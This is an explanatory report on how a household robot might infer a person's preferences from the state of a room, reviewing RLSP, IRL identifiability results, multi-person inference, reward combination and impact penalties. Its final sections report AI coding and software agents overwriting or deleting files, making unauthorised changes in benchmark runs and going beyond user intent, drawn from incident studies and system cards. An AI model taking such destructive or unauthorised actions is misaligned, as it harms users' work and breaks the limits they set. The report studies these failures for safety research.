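The likelihood of a goal u is high if someone who wanted u would probably have chosen that pattern. It is low if most other patterns would have served u equally well. We would not say that an object wants to increase disorder, for example, because disorder increases with or without it. For the same reason, we would not count dust as something Alice wanted.

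Oesterheld avoids naming the agents by applying the formula to every finite pattern at every moment, hoping that meaningless patterns will turn out to have no real preferences. This is far too much to calculate for a living room. He also says that the prior is ultimately subjective and that there is no hidden true intention for the formula to discover. The formula therefore defines preferences more than it detects them. Alice's robot has an easier problem in one respect, because its actions can please or annoy a real person.

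Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any test of whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choices about where it ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal.

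Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. It doesn't imply that every choice of boundary is equally good. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, and treating Alice as an agent is plainly more useful than treating her vase as one. The difficult cases fall in between, such as the cleaner, a robot vacuum, or a heating timer that Alice set three years ago.

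### Alice might be bad at getting what she wants

Suppose the robot has correctly identified Alice and knows everything she did. It still can't read off her preferences without assuming something about how she turns them into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this connection a planner, and write a person's behaviour as

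π = p(R)

where R is the reward and p is the planner. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. In the simplest cases, the person might have no preferences and just follow a fixed routine. She might also want to do exactly what she does, or want the opposite and always choose the worst action.

The last possibility also applies to the vase. An Alice who wants the vase broken, but favours worse actions exactly as strongly as the usual Alice favours better ones, also leaves it intact with probability 0.544. We therefore cannot distinguish her from an Alice who wants it intact and usually acts sensibly by observing whether the vase is broken.

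Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't work, because the strange explanations are among the simplest. Describing a routine takes less information than describing a person's real goals together with all her biases. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic explanation also produces an opposite explanation of about the same complexity. Their argument depends on measuring complexity in a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

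They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. RLSP's normative assumption is that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. This rules out the perverse Alice, but the assumption is more doubtful for ordinary failings. If Alice keeps a treadmill in the bedroom and never uses it, RLSP has to treat the unused treadmill as what she wants, while she might say she wants to exercise and keeps failing to.

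One way round this is to learn the planner, meaning how rewards lead to behaviour, from people whose preferences are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that do this. A robot could learn about unused treadmills this way, but somebody still has to say what the people in the examples really wanted.

### What a finished room allows

Recorded behaviour has a further advantage when a person acts in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof from 2022 that if the dynamics of those environments differ enough, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even when the learner can't fully identify it. A single room has only one set of dynamics, so it can't meet this condition. Kenton and colleagues also assume that the observer can run experiments, and leave finding agents by observation alone to later work.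 The robot can ask Alice questions today, but it can't test what she would have done last year if a pipe had been a different width.

Differences within the room can sometimes take the place of an experiment. One rock that fits one pipe could be an accident, but if ten pipes of different widths each contained a rock of the right size, almost anyone would suspect that a person had put them there. In Alice's kitchen, glasses on the high shelves and plastic cups on the low ones suggest that somebody took breakage into account. Such a pattern comes close to the test Kenton and colleagues propose, because it shows different choices where actions would have had different effects.

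Such a pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment because something other than a person's intention may have produced it. Rivers also sort stones by size, and the glasses may be on the high shelf because that shelf was empty on the day Alice bought them. The robot would need to know how often such patterns arise without anyone intending them, which again requires knowing the dynamics.

### Whether a good world model would supply the answer

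Shah isn't very worried about this need to know the dynamics, since he expects powerful AI systems to understand how the world works. This is a good reply for dust and toy trains, and present language models already know enough to avoid those mistakes. A better model could also fill in most of the facts in the table of assumptions, including who was probably at home and which shelves they could reach.

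A model can predict a room well without dividing it into people and things. It might learn that kitchens get messier in the evening and cleaner on Mondays without representing Alice or the cleaner. Another model might make the same predictions and represent both. More observations of the same kitchen wouldn't show which model to use to infer what Alice wants.

The robot could ask the model a more specific question, such as what the house would look like if Alice had been away for the past year. This test correctly attributes the apples in the basket to her, but not the dust. It fails for the vase, which would also be intact if she had been away, so the test treats the vase's survival as unrelated to her.

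To infer whether Alice cares about the vase, the robot has to compare her with someone who lived in the same house and didn't care about vases. RLSP already does this, but its indifferent Alice is far too destructive. A model that had learned from many homes could do much better, because it could estimate how often people knock over things they don't mind breaking.

That would make the evidence about the vase much more reliable. Someone would still have to tell the model whose preferences to infer, and the model would have to describe them using some set of features. It could probably guess that Alice's wishes count for more than the burglar's, since almost everyone who wrote its training text would agree. The training text would offer less guidance when the cleaner, who works in the kitchen every week, keeps the knives in a different drawer from the one Alice would choose.

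## What an arrangement leaves out or misstates

Even if the robot has correctly worked out that Alice acted, what she was able to do and how the house changes by itself, the state of the house can still mislead it about what she wants. RLSP assumes that she could affect the things she cares about, that she had finished what she was doing when the robot arrived, that her preferences never changed and that she lived alone. If any of these assumptions is false, RLSP can infer the wrong preferences even when its calculations are exact.

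### Quasars and oxygen

Shah points out that people can't affect a quasar, the extremely bright centre of a distant galaxy. The sky would look the same whatever people wanted, so observing it doesn't change the weight the learner gives quasars from its prior value. If the prior is centred on zero, the learner returns a weight of zero, which looks the same as a finding that people don't care about quasars. The same problem applies to things Alice can't change about her flat, such as the street noise and the colour of the landlord's front door.

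A learner can avoid this mistake by tracking its uncertainty. The version of RLSP that returns a full posterior would assign a 50% chance to Alice wanting fewer quasars, because it has learned nothing about them. A robot using that estimate could at least detect that it needed to ask.

Shah and colleagues explain that RLSP would not infer people's strong preference for oxygen, because the atmosphere meets it in spite of what people do. The algorithm assumes that the world suits people because they arranged it, but in this case people evolved to suit the air that was already there.

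Shah adds that the learner might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide, since they keep adding it to the air. People burn fuel to stay warm and to travel, but a learner without features for warmth and travel could explain the burning only by the carbon dioxide it produces. Adding those features would correct this mistake but wouldn't reveal the preference for oxygen. To infer that preference, the learner would need evidence from places where the air is bad, such as divers carrying tanks or people opening a window in a stuffy room. Language models could fill this gap because people have written about needing oxygen, but they would be less help with a need that nobody has written about because it has always been met.

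### When people can't have what they want

Bob would like his messy room to be clean, but he is too busy to clean it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean room is worth 2 to him, an evening of paid work is worth 5, and he only has time for one of them. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, he leaves the room messy 95% of the time. If a clean room were worth nothing to him, he would leave it messy 99% of the time, so the mess is almost no evidence of whether he wants a clean room.

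A learner with no information about the work models Bob's evening as free. Under that model, he leaves the mess 12% of the time if he wants a clean room and 50% of the time if he doesn't care, so the mess counts as evidence that he doesn't care, at odds of about four to one. Correcting this requires modeling whatever else Bob could have done with his time and money. The bedroom may contain no sign of these alternatives, although a calendar on the wall would help.

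Economists have argued about such inferences since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed working out consumers' preferences from what they buy. His theory of revealed preference takes the budget into account. Buying tea shows that Alice prefers it to coffee only if she could have afforded coffee. A robot in her kitchen can see the tea but not her budget, so it can't tell from the tea alone whether she prefers it.

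The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that choices can mislead even when an observer knows all the options. In one of his examples, a guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, though she would have taken one if there had been two. A learner that found the apple might infer that she doesn't like apples, unless it knew about table manners.

People may also stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compares them to the fox in the fable, which decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. He calls the resulting preferences adaptive, and distinguishes them from those of a person who deliberately trains herself to want less. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government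 programme encouraged them to question it. They then demanded clean water and electricity.

Better inference can't solve this problem. A learner that knew about Bob's evenings could find out that he still wants a tidy room. But in the village, a learner with perfect information might have correctly found that the women weren't asking for clean water, and a robot that relied on this finding would have helped keep things as they were.

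Nussbaum's answer is a list of things that everyone should be able to have, such as good health, even if they have learned to accept less. This protects people with low expectations, but a robot that applied such a list might furnish Alice's flat when she likes it bare. It would do better to offer her a chair and see whether she keeps it, although the offer might change what she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most work on aligning AI with human preferences has not yet applied the lessons of such debates.

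### Moving boxes and an old piano

RLSP models Alice's behaviour only up to s_0, the state the robot first observes, so it assumes that she acted only for rewards she would receive by then. In Shah's example, a robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, finds her living room full of boxes and infers that she likes having them there.

Suppose that packing takes Alice 1 unit of effort today and saves her 3 units tomorrow. If the learner counts only today's effort, it predicts that an Alice who is indifferent to boxes will pack 27% of the time. Raising that probability to 88% requires giving boxes a weight of +3. If the learner also counts tomorrow's saving, it predicts 88% with a weight of zero.

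The learner should therefore model Alice as someone who will go on living after the robot arrives. Shah says there was no good reason for the finite horizon. He and his colleagues took it from IRL, where it makes more sense because the learner sees a whole demonstration. They noticed the mistake when they were nearly done, and kept the finite version because it worked well enough. The learner's model also has to include the possibility that Alice is moving, so that it can treat the boxes as evidence of a move, as most human visitors would.

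An arrangement can also reflect preferences that someone no longer has. RLSP uses the same weights for all T steps, so it cannot represent that Alice gave up the piano two years ago. It might infer that she still wants a piano in her living room, when she may only be keeping it because pianos are hard to get rid of. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) explains that people's surroundings, past behaviour and life history can all influence their preferences. An intact vase is good evidence only after people have walked past it for months, so the learner needs a long horizon, but the further back it looks, the more it learns about preferences that Alice may no longer have.

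The learner could rely more on recent traces and allow the weights to drift over time. Dust helps identify old traces, because a thick layer on the piano lid shows that nobody has played for a long time. The robot could also ask Alice, but people don't always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can influence the answer.

### Someone who is still learning what she likes

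A person's behaviour can change even when their preferences don't. Someone who has just moved into a home might hang their keys on a hook, then try a drawer and then a bowl before finding out what suits them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two models of how such a person learns to study what an observer can infer from watching them.

One model assumes only that a person has no regret in the long run. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not making the best choice every time, and "no regret" means that the average amount missed per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can find a good action for her by predicting that her most recent choice is best. In the simplest case, with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than hers, because the observer makes the same choices one step later.

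However, the observer can't generally learn how she values the other options. The proof uses someone who always makes the same choice, such as hanging her keys on the hook. She might strongly prefer the hook or not care where the keys go, and she has no regret in either case. Whatever the observer guesses, its total error grows in proportion to time in at least one case.

The other model assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and that her estimates of the rewards approach the true values over time. Her mistakes are then informative, because she makes costly ones less often. The observer works out p(a), the share of the time she has chosen each option, and calculates

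R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options)

If Alice used the hook on 70 days out of 100, the drawer on 20 and the bowl on 10, the scores at β = 1 are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in these scores. If the total error in Alice's own estimates grows like the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks. The limit applies only after she has tried every option at least once, and it is weak if she almost never chooses some of them.

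| What the observer wants to learn | Person with no regret in the long run | Boltzmann-rational person who is learning |
|---|---|---|
| A good action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| How likely she is to choose each option | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| How much she values each option | Proved possible only for the best one to be identified, not its size | Proved possible |

No method can guarantee to recover the sizes of the rewards for the person with no regret. The conjectures for the Boltzmann-rational person concern tighter limits on the error. In the simplest case, the scores already give a weaker guarantee about her best action. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best option.

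Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the observer sees every choice. Their impossibility result should also apply to a snapshot, because someone who sees only the finished room has less information than someone who watched Alice arrange it. The method of counting choices doesn't work on a snapshot, since one look at the hook doesn't show how many times Alice made each choice.

Copying Alice's latest choice might still partly work. Her keys are where she last put them, after months of trying other places. But her pans may still be where she put them on the day she moved in, before she knew how she would use the kitchen. A robot should therefore treat the positions of things she handles often as stronger evidence of her preferences than the positions of things she rarely moves. RLSP could represent this by letting β rise over the horizon, which would treat her early choices as less reliable.

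### Two people in one flat

Lindner and Shah describe as an open question how to learn from a state that several people have shaped. RLSP would attribute everything in a shared flat to one person. Suppose Alice wants the living room at 22 degrees, her flatmate Carol wants it at 18, and the thermostat is set to 20. RLSP would infer that somebody likes 20 degrees. That setting may be a fair compromise while both are at home, but it is wrong for Alice when Carol goes away for a month.

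The thermostat also doesn't show how they agreed on 20. If the setting is a weighted average of what they want, then

setting = w × Alice's ideal + (1 − w) × Carol's ideal

Suppose a thermostat setting is a weighted average of Alice's and Carol's ideal temperatures, where w is the weight on Alice's. A setting of 20 could come from ideals of 22 and 18 with an equal say (w = 0.5), or from ideals of 23 and 19 with w = 0.25. If Carol owns the flat and decides alone, w is 0 and the setting contains no information about what Alice wants. When one person makes the rules, the learner should treat them as limits on what the other could do, like a locked door. But it needs other evidence to learn the rules, because one thermostat setting can't determine both ideals and w.

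Attributing a state to one person causes less error when the state required everyone's cooperation. A vase on the floor survives only if everyone who passes it avoids breaking it. Suppose Alice and Carol each pass it three times, each is equally likely to care about it (a weight of −1) or not, and neither thinks about what the other will do. The intact vase then raises the probability that each woman cares to 0.81, the same as if she lived alone.

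By contrast, one person can fill a basket with apples. Suppose someone who wants apples picked fills the basket with probability 0.8, and someone who doesn't with probability 0.05. If Alice lives alone, a full basket makes it 94% likely that she wants apples picked. If Carol lives there too, the probability is only 66%, because Carol may have picked them. This supports Shah and Krasheninnikov's suggestion that a learner could model several people as having different tasks but the same preferences about what to leave alone.

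Flatmates' choices can depend on what they expect each other to do. Carol may see no point in cleaning the kitchen if she expects Alice to make it dirty again by the evening, and Alice may think the same about Carol. They could both want a clean kitchen and still leave it dirty, and RLSP might then infer that whoever lives there likes dirt.

The dirty kitchen is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows how little an observer can learn from seeing one equilibrium. In its example, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If both hunt the stag, the observer learns that neither would gain by being the only one to switch, but the rewards they would get if both hunted hares could be anything. Similarly, the dirty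 kitchen shows that neither flatmate would gain by cleaning it alone, but not how much they would both like it clean.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose giving each player a bonus for unpredictability, as RLSP's model of Alice does. The players then sometimes try other options, which reveals more about their rewards. The bonus is also meant to ensure a single equilibrium, but this works only if the players' choices are noisy enough relative to the stakes. Suppose Alice and Carol share a set of keys, and each gets a reward of 3 if both use the same place, the hook or the drawer, and 0 otherwise. At β = 1 there are still three equilibria: both use the hook 93% of the time, both use the drawer 93% of the time, or both choose at random. Keys on the hook may therefore reflect a habit the flatmates fell into, even if neither prefers the hook.

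Several methods infer a separate reward for each person from recordings of a group. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) recovered rewards that correlated highly with the true ones. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) also estimates how sophisticated each person's reasoning is, and applies the method to driving data. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) learns a separate estimate of long-term value for each group member. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) runs ordinary single-person IRL for each team member while accounting for how the others will behave.

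All four methods need recorded behaviour, but the last looks the easiest to adapt to a finished room. A learner could start with a guess about how Carol behaves, treat her as part of the dynamics and run RLSP for Alice. It could then swap their roles and repeat until the answers stopped changing. This would take much more computation, because two people with four moves each produce 16 combinations at every step, and the learner would have to track both positions.

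Even then, the learner might find that one person likes apples and the other likes tidy shelves without knowing which is which. If Alice and Carol can do the same things and could have started in the same places, swapping their rewards leaves the probability of s_0 unchanged. Carol's bedroom, a shelf that only Alice can reach, or a snapshot from a week when one of them was away could help show who wanted what.

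### Code that a model wrote

AI systems now produce part of what people leave behind, and that work may reflect habits from training that the user never asked for. There is some evidence of this in *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 20,000 code repositories linked to research papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case, which joins words with underscores, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The language models tested in the study also used this style more than human programmers did. But some of the naming trends began before language models were widely used, so the models can't be the only cause.

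Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, found that naming became less varied around 2023 and 2024 in several of the six programming languages they studied. But in five of the six, people closer in the collaboration network still named things more alike, even in recent repositories. Human conventions therefore seem to survive, although the similarity could also come from close collaborators giving the same instructions to the same AI tool. The study can't show that AI caused the loss of variety, and it could identify AI use only from messages programmers left with their code.

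A learner that attributes all the code to its owner could become far too confident about her preferences. Suppose a programmer who likes snake_case uses it for 95% of names, and one who dislikes it uses it for 20%. Each snake_case name is then 4.75 times as probable if the owner likes the style as if she dislikes it. If a model writes four fifths of the code and uses snake_case 90% of the time regardless of her preference, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Starting from even odds, after ten independent snake_case names, a learner that attributed them all to her would put the odds that she likes the style at nearly six million to one, when they should be about six to one.

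How much of a person's style survives also depends on how she uses the model. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to solve Python programming problems, sometimes by revising a human solution. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same mix of words, the revised code scored 0.50 against the human solution, while code the model wrote from scratch scored 0.25. Newer models may behave differently.

The learner could treat the model's usual style as part of the dynamics, as RLSP does with the moving toy train, and look for departures from it. If a programmer keeps changing the names the model chose, her edits are good evidence of what she wants. Names she leaves unchanged are weaker evidence, because she may never have read them.

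## How an inferred preference should guide action

Shah says that the purpose of RLSP was never to have the robot simply do whatever scores highest under its estimate of Alice's weights. The inferred reward favours leaving things as they are, while Alice presumably bought the robot to get things done.

In his dissertation, Shah calls this preference for the observed state, s_0, a status quo bias. Since s_0 gets one of the highest scores, a robot with no other goal would stand still or keep everything in place. If Alice had left plates on the table and later began to clear them, the robot might have a reason to put them back.

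The bias has exceptions, such as the robot that kept picking apples, but they occur only when a feature can change further in the direction Alice was already changing it.

Shah argues that even a clever robot mostly can't improve on Alice's arrangements without a good model of human mistakes. Suppose Alice keeps her heavy pans on a high shelf because she never thought of using the low one. A learner that assumes she chose almost rationally infers that she likes her pans up high, so it counts moving them as a loss. The usual model of almost rational choice, Boltzmann rationality, allows for random slips but not for a mistake she makes every time.

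In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah describes one such systematic mistake. Someone may prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but on day 30 want the single chocolate immediately. In earlier research, he tried to learn biases like this together with the reward, though Armstrong and Mindermann's result means this requires extra assumptions.

### Adding the instruction to the inferred reward

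In the gridworlds, Shah and colleagues got their robot moving by adding the inferred and specified rewards:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

A larger λ gives the instruction more influence. In an example with invented numbers, Alice asks the robot to clear the table. The specified reward gives 1 for a cleared table and another 0.5 for finishing early, which the robot can do by taking a path that breaks the vase. The inferred reward subtracts 1 for a broken vase. It also subtracts 1 for a cleared table, because Alice had left plates on it.

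With λ below 1, the robot does nothing. Between 1 and 2 it clears the table and walks around the vase, and above 2 it clears the table and breaks the vase. If the inferred reward subtracted 3 for a cleared table, no value of λ would give the right behaviour. The robot would do nothing up to about 2.7, and above that it would clear the table and break the vase. Because λ scales the whole instruction, a value high enough to override the inferred preference about the plates would also override the one about the vase.

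### Starting from the instruction instead

The other rule in the 2019 paper centres RLSP's prior on the instruction, θ_spec, instead of on zero. The algorithm then starts from the instruction and adjusts it to fit s_0, and the robot can use the result directly.

This looks more principled than adding two rewards, but it can cancel the instruction. Suppose Alice tells the robot to flatten a cardboard box, and the box takes the place of the vase in the three-step example, so she could have flattened it at any step and didn't. The instruction puts a weight of +2 on "flattened". These are the final weights, with λ = 1 for the additive rule:

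| Standard deviation of the prior | Adding the two rewards | Centring the prior on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.60 | +1.29 |
| 1 | +1.08 | −0.06 |

In the bottom right cell, the robot leaves the box alone. The algorithm treats the intact box as evidence against the instruction, on the assumption that someone who wanted the box flat would have flattened it already.

Shah and colleagues explain that the prior wrongly implies that, before the robot sees the room, Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she specified. The two rewards will differ in a predictable way, since Alice has arranged the room to suit herself and gives the robot an instruction because she wants something in it changed. But the prior still has to favour θ_spec, or the robot will ignore what she asked for.

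"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares the two rules in the vase room, the toy train room and the battery world. It fixes λ at 1, varies the standard deviation of the prior, and measures how much of the achievable true reward the robot collects. With ordinary planning, the two rules often produced identical behaviour, so the paper also tests planners that act somewhat randomly, which makes small differences visible. The rules performed similarly overall, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust. Adding also works when the two rewards use different features.

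None of the instructions in these worlds required the robot to undo something Alice had arranged, so a problem like the one with the box was unlikely to appear. Real chores often do require this. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe chores as ways in which we want our house to be different from how it is now. An instruction will therefore tend to conflict with what the state of the house suggests about the thing to be changed, even when both are accurate.

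A more promising prior comes from inverse reward design, which treats a specified reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she tested the reward in a training environment and kept it because it led to good behaviour there. If that environment had no vases, she would have written the same reward whether or not she cared about them, so the missing vase weight is not evidence of her wishes about vases. Shah thinks this prior would combine well with RLSP, but that is hard to test because nobody has lived in the environments that researchers use for inverse reward design.

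### Keeping the disagreement open

Adding two conflicting rewards produces a single answer, with no sign of the conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. The options cost $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight (weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour), but her past bookings suggest she wants the cheapest (−9 and −1). Adding the rewards with equal weight gives −10 per dollar and −10 per hour, so the assistant books the 5-hour flight. That might be the right choice, but it would be more sensible to ask Alice before booking.

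Using Bayes' rule to combine two conflicting inferred rewards may give a meaningless result. If the model behind one of them is wrong, every candidate for Alice's true reward will look very unlikely according to one source or the other, and the calculation will pick whichever is least unlikely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the robot fall back on a wide range of possible rewards.

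Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) simulates a robot that follows one reward part of the time and the other reward the rest of the time. It then uses IRL to find a single reward that would explain the robot's behaviour, and repeats this with different proportions. Following any of the resulting rewards is provably at least as good for Alice as following the worse of the two originals. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other. The table compares both methods with adding the two rewards and with a bell curve centred on their average.

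| Method | Allows for errors in individual weights | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Acts on what both rewards agree on | Gives both rewards similar influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | No | No | If the whole behaviour matches | No |
| Bell curve | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, even on single features | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mix of the weights agrees too | Yes |

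No method picks the right action in every case. In a small cooking world, two rewards could describe Alice's preferences. One strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. If each reward might be wrong about her favourite, Alice may want pasta, and the robot should save the flour. If the rewards are right about her behaviour, she wants cake or toast, and the robot should turn the flour into dough.

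In one test, RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 for cakes because the kitchen already contained one. The specified reward also favoured cake, so this was a mild test. Every method made another cake except the bell curve, which allowed for the possibility that Alice disliked cake.

### What always holds and what Alice wants today

Much of the conflict would disappear if the robot could ignore the errand Alice happened to be on and keep only the frame part of her reward, such as not breaking vases. Shah and colleagues would then use

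θ_final = θ_frame + λθ_spec

Besides comparing several people, another suggested way to find the frame part is to model Alice as pursuing several subgoals and look for the weights the subgoals share.

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) tested a similar division on simulated robot arms. They assumed the task part was known and learned a shared "common-sense" part from recorded demonstrations. In one experiment, the common-sense part was moving the arm at a certain speed. When they learned this part from one kind of task, new arms reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on that task but only 20% to 50% on others. A reward learned from a variety of tasks at once transferred better to other tasks.

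This supports the idea that variety helps to separate the two parts, but Alice's robot has much less information. In their single-task experiments, Glazer and colleagues used 60,000 recorded runs from each expert and knew what each expert was trying to do. A single snapshot of a room includes no recorded runs and doesn't show what the person was trying to do. Alice can also give an instruction about a standing condition, for instance when she decides to sell the piano that nobody was supposed to move.

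### Asking Alice

Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot might tell Alice about the conflict and ask what she wants instead of combining the rewards. The version of RLSP that returns a full posterior would help it choose its questions. It could ask about features whose weights are uncertain, and about those whose weights are clear but contradict the instruction. When it can't ask, it could choose a plan that is acceptable under all the plausible weights.

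Recent work on software agents gives a rough idea of how much asking the user reduces task completion. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that counts every change the user hadn't authorised. On a subset of the tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the benchmark, which doesn't simulate a full conversation with the user.

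### A reward that only Alice knows

Shah's dissertation puts this in a different framework, in which the robot has to maximise a reward function that only the human knows. Learning from the state of the world helps the robot do so by giving it a prior belief about the reward, which it updates as it interacts with the human.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *2020 Progress Report* describes the assistance game, a model in which the machine has no fixed, known objective and receives information about people's preferences while it is running. According to the report, machines designed this way act cautiously, defer to people and let people switch them off.

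An invented example shows how this could handle the plates. After seeing them on the table, the robot is 80% sure that Alice wants the table left alone. She then asks it to clear the table. The probability of that request is 0.3 if she wants the table cleared and 0.01 if she doesn't, so the robot is now 88% sure that she wants it cleared. Its belief about the vase stays the same, because the request was equally likely whether or not she cared about the vase. With a fixed λ, the robot couldn't put less weight on its inference about the plates without also putting less weight on its inference about the vase.

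This is a better way to think about the problem, but it replaces λ with a model of how Alice's wishes lead to her requests. If that model or the one behind RLSP is wrong, the robot faces the problem with Bayes' rule that Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe. The robot would also need to allow for Alice changing her mind, since she may have wanted the plates there only until dinner was over.

### Inferring preferences or penalising impact

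Impact penalties are a way to make a robot cautious without inferring human preferences. Shah says people want these penalties to prevent catastrophes, leave the robot able to do what we want, and not depend on human values. He thinks it is very hard to achieve all three. He worries that with relative reachability or attainable utility, a small penalty won't prevent every catastrophe, a large one will block useful work, and one in between may have both problems.

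A safeguard that doesn't depend on human values is most useful when the robot has misunderstood Alice. A penalty on lost options would still discourage the robot from doing anything drastic, whereas a safeguard based on the same misunderstanding would fail along with the rest of the system. The penalty also works where Alice has left no evidence, as with the far-away vase. A careful designer could start with a very large penalty and slowly reduce it until the robot became useful.

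Preference inference gives up this independence so that the robot can make changes people want, such as putting a new battery in the toy train. Almost every useful household task uses something up, so a robot that can't tell wanted changes from unwanted ones will either get very little done or need a penalty for changes that is too weak to protect much.

Shah wants RLSP to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about preferences without giving the people in charge more work. He doesn't present it as a replacement for impact penalties. When a reader asked what would prevent catastrophe in a system that used RLSP, he answered that this depended more on the rest of the system. He also concedes that RLSP is fragile when its model of the world is slightly wrong.

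He suggests that a reward that mostly favours the status quo may be safer to maximise than one learned from a large amount of recorded behaviour, even if it captures less of what people care about. He still expects learning from recorded behaviour to work better overall.

The two approaches can also work together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapt attainable utility so that it measures losses under the rewards Alice might plausibly have:

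Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, do nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

Here r is drawn from the robot's distribution over Alice's possible rewards. In the example at the start of the report, the intact vase left the robot 70% sure that Alice wanted it whole. If breaking it would reduce her reward by 5 in that case, and by nothing under the other hypotheses, the expected impact is 3.5. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot would accept a detour that reduces its own reward by less than 3.5. Moving a newspaper would carry no penalty if Alice didn't mind under any plausible hypothesis.

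They also apply the penalty when the robot chooses its next action but not when it plans ahead. The robot can then begin a plan that might lead to something irreversible, and stop to find out more when it reaches that step. In the cooking world, a robot unsure whether Alice wanted cake or toast should make the dough, which both need, and then wait. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the reward for toast overwhelmed the reward for cake least often, although the robot sometimes didn't even make the dough. This looks like the best of the proposals, but they tested it only in a toy kitchen with known dynamics and left it to later work to have the robot ask for information.

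### How researchers now test for side effects

Side effects have become a practical problem for software agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of agents harming files. Overwriting accounts for 44% of the reports and deletion for 39%. In 42% of the reports, there was harm outside the project the agent was working on. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), nearly 60% of reported incidents with coding agents caused high or critical damage. People are more likely to report serious accidents, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm.

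In SABench, agents from 11 models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate varied with the existing state. It was about 22% in tasks where the target belonged to something larger, such as a recurring series of meetings, and 9% in tasks where the target stood alone. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

SABench scores agents against a list of permitted changes for each task. For example, if old calendar entries show that Alice always tells the other guests when she moves a meeting, an agent gets no credit for noticing this, and telling the guests without being asked counts as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges that the list leaves out other things a thoughtful human assistant might do, but defends this as a tradeoff for scoring that others can check.

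More information about the state helps agents avoid some accidents. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a shop's database in which two customers matched the same search. When the search returned only the wrong customer's record, agents often changed that customer's account. They did so less often when it returned every match. The extra records helped the agents work out which customer the user meant, but contained no evidence of what either customer valued.

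OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also built a test of whether the model preserves a user's changes.

Later models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 tends to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data, in browsing and office work.

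The training for GPT-5.3-Codex amounts to a deliberate status quo bias towards the user's work. The model doesn't have to infer why the user made an edit. The edits also appear while the model is working, so they are easier to recognise as someone else's than the changes Alice's robot finds, which were all made before it arrived.

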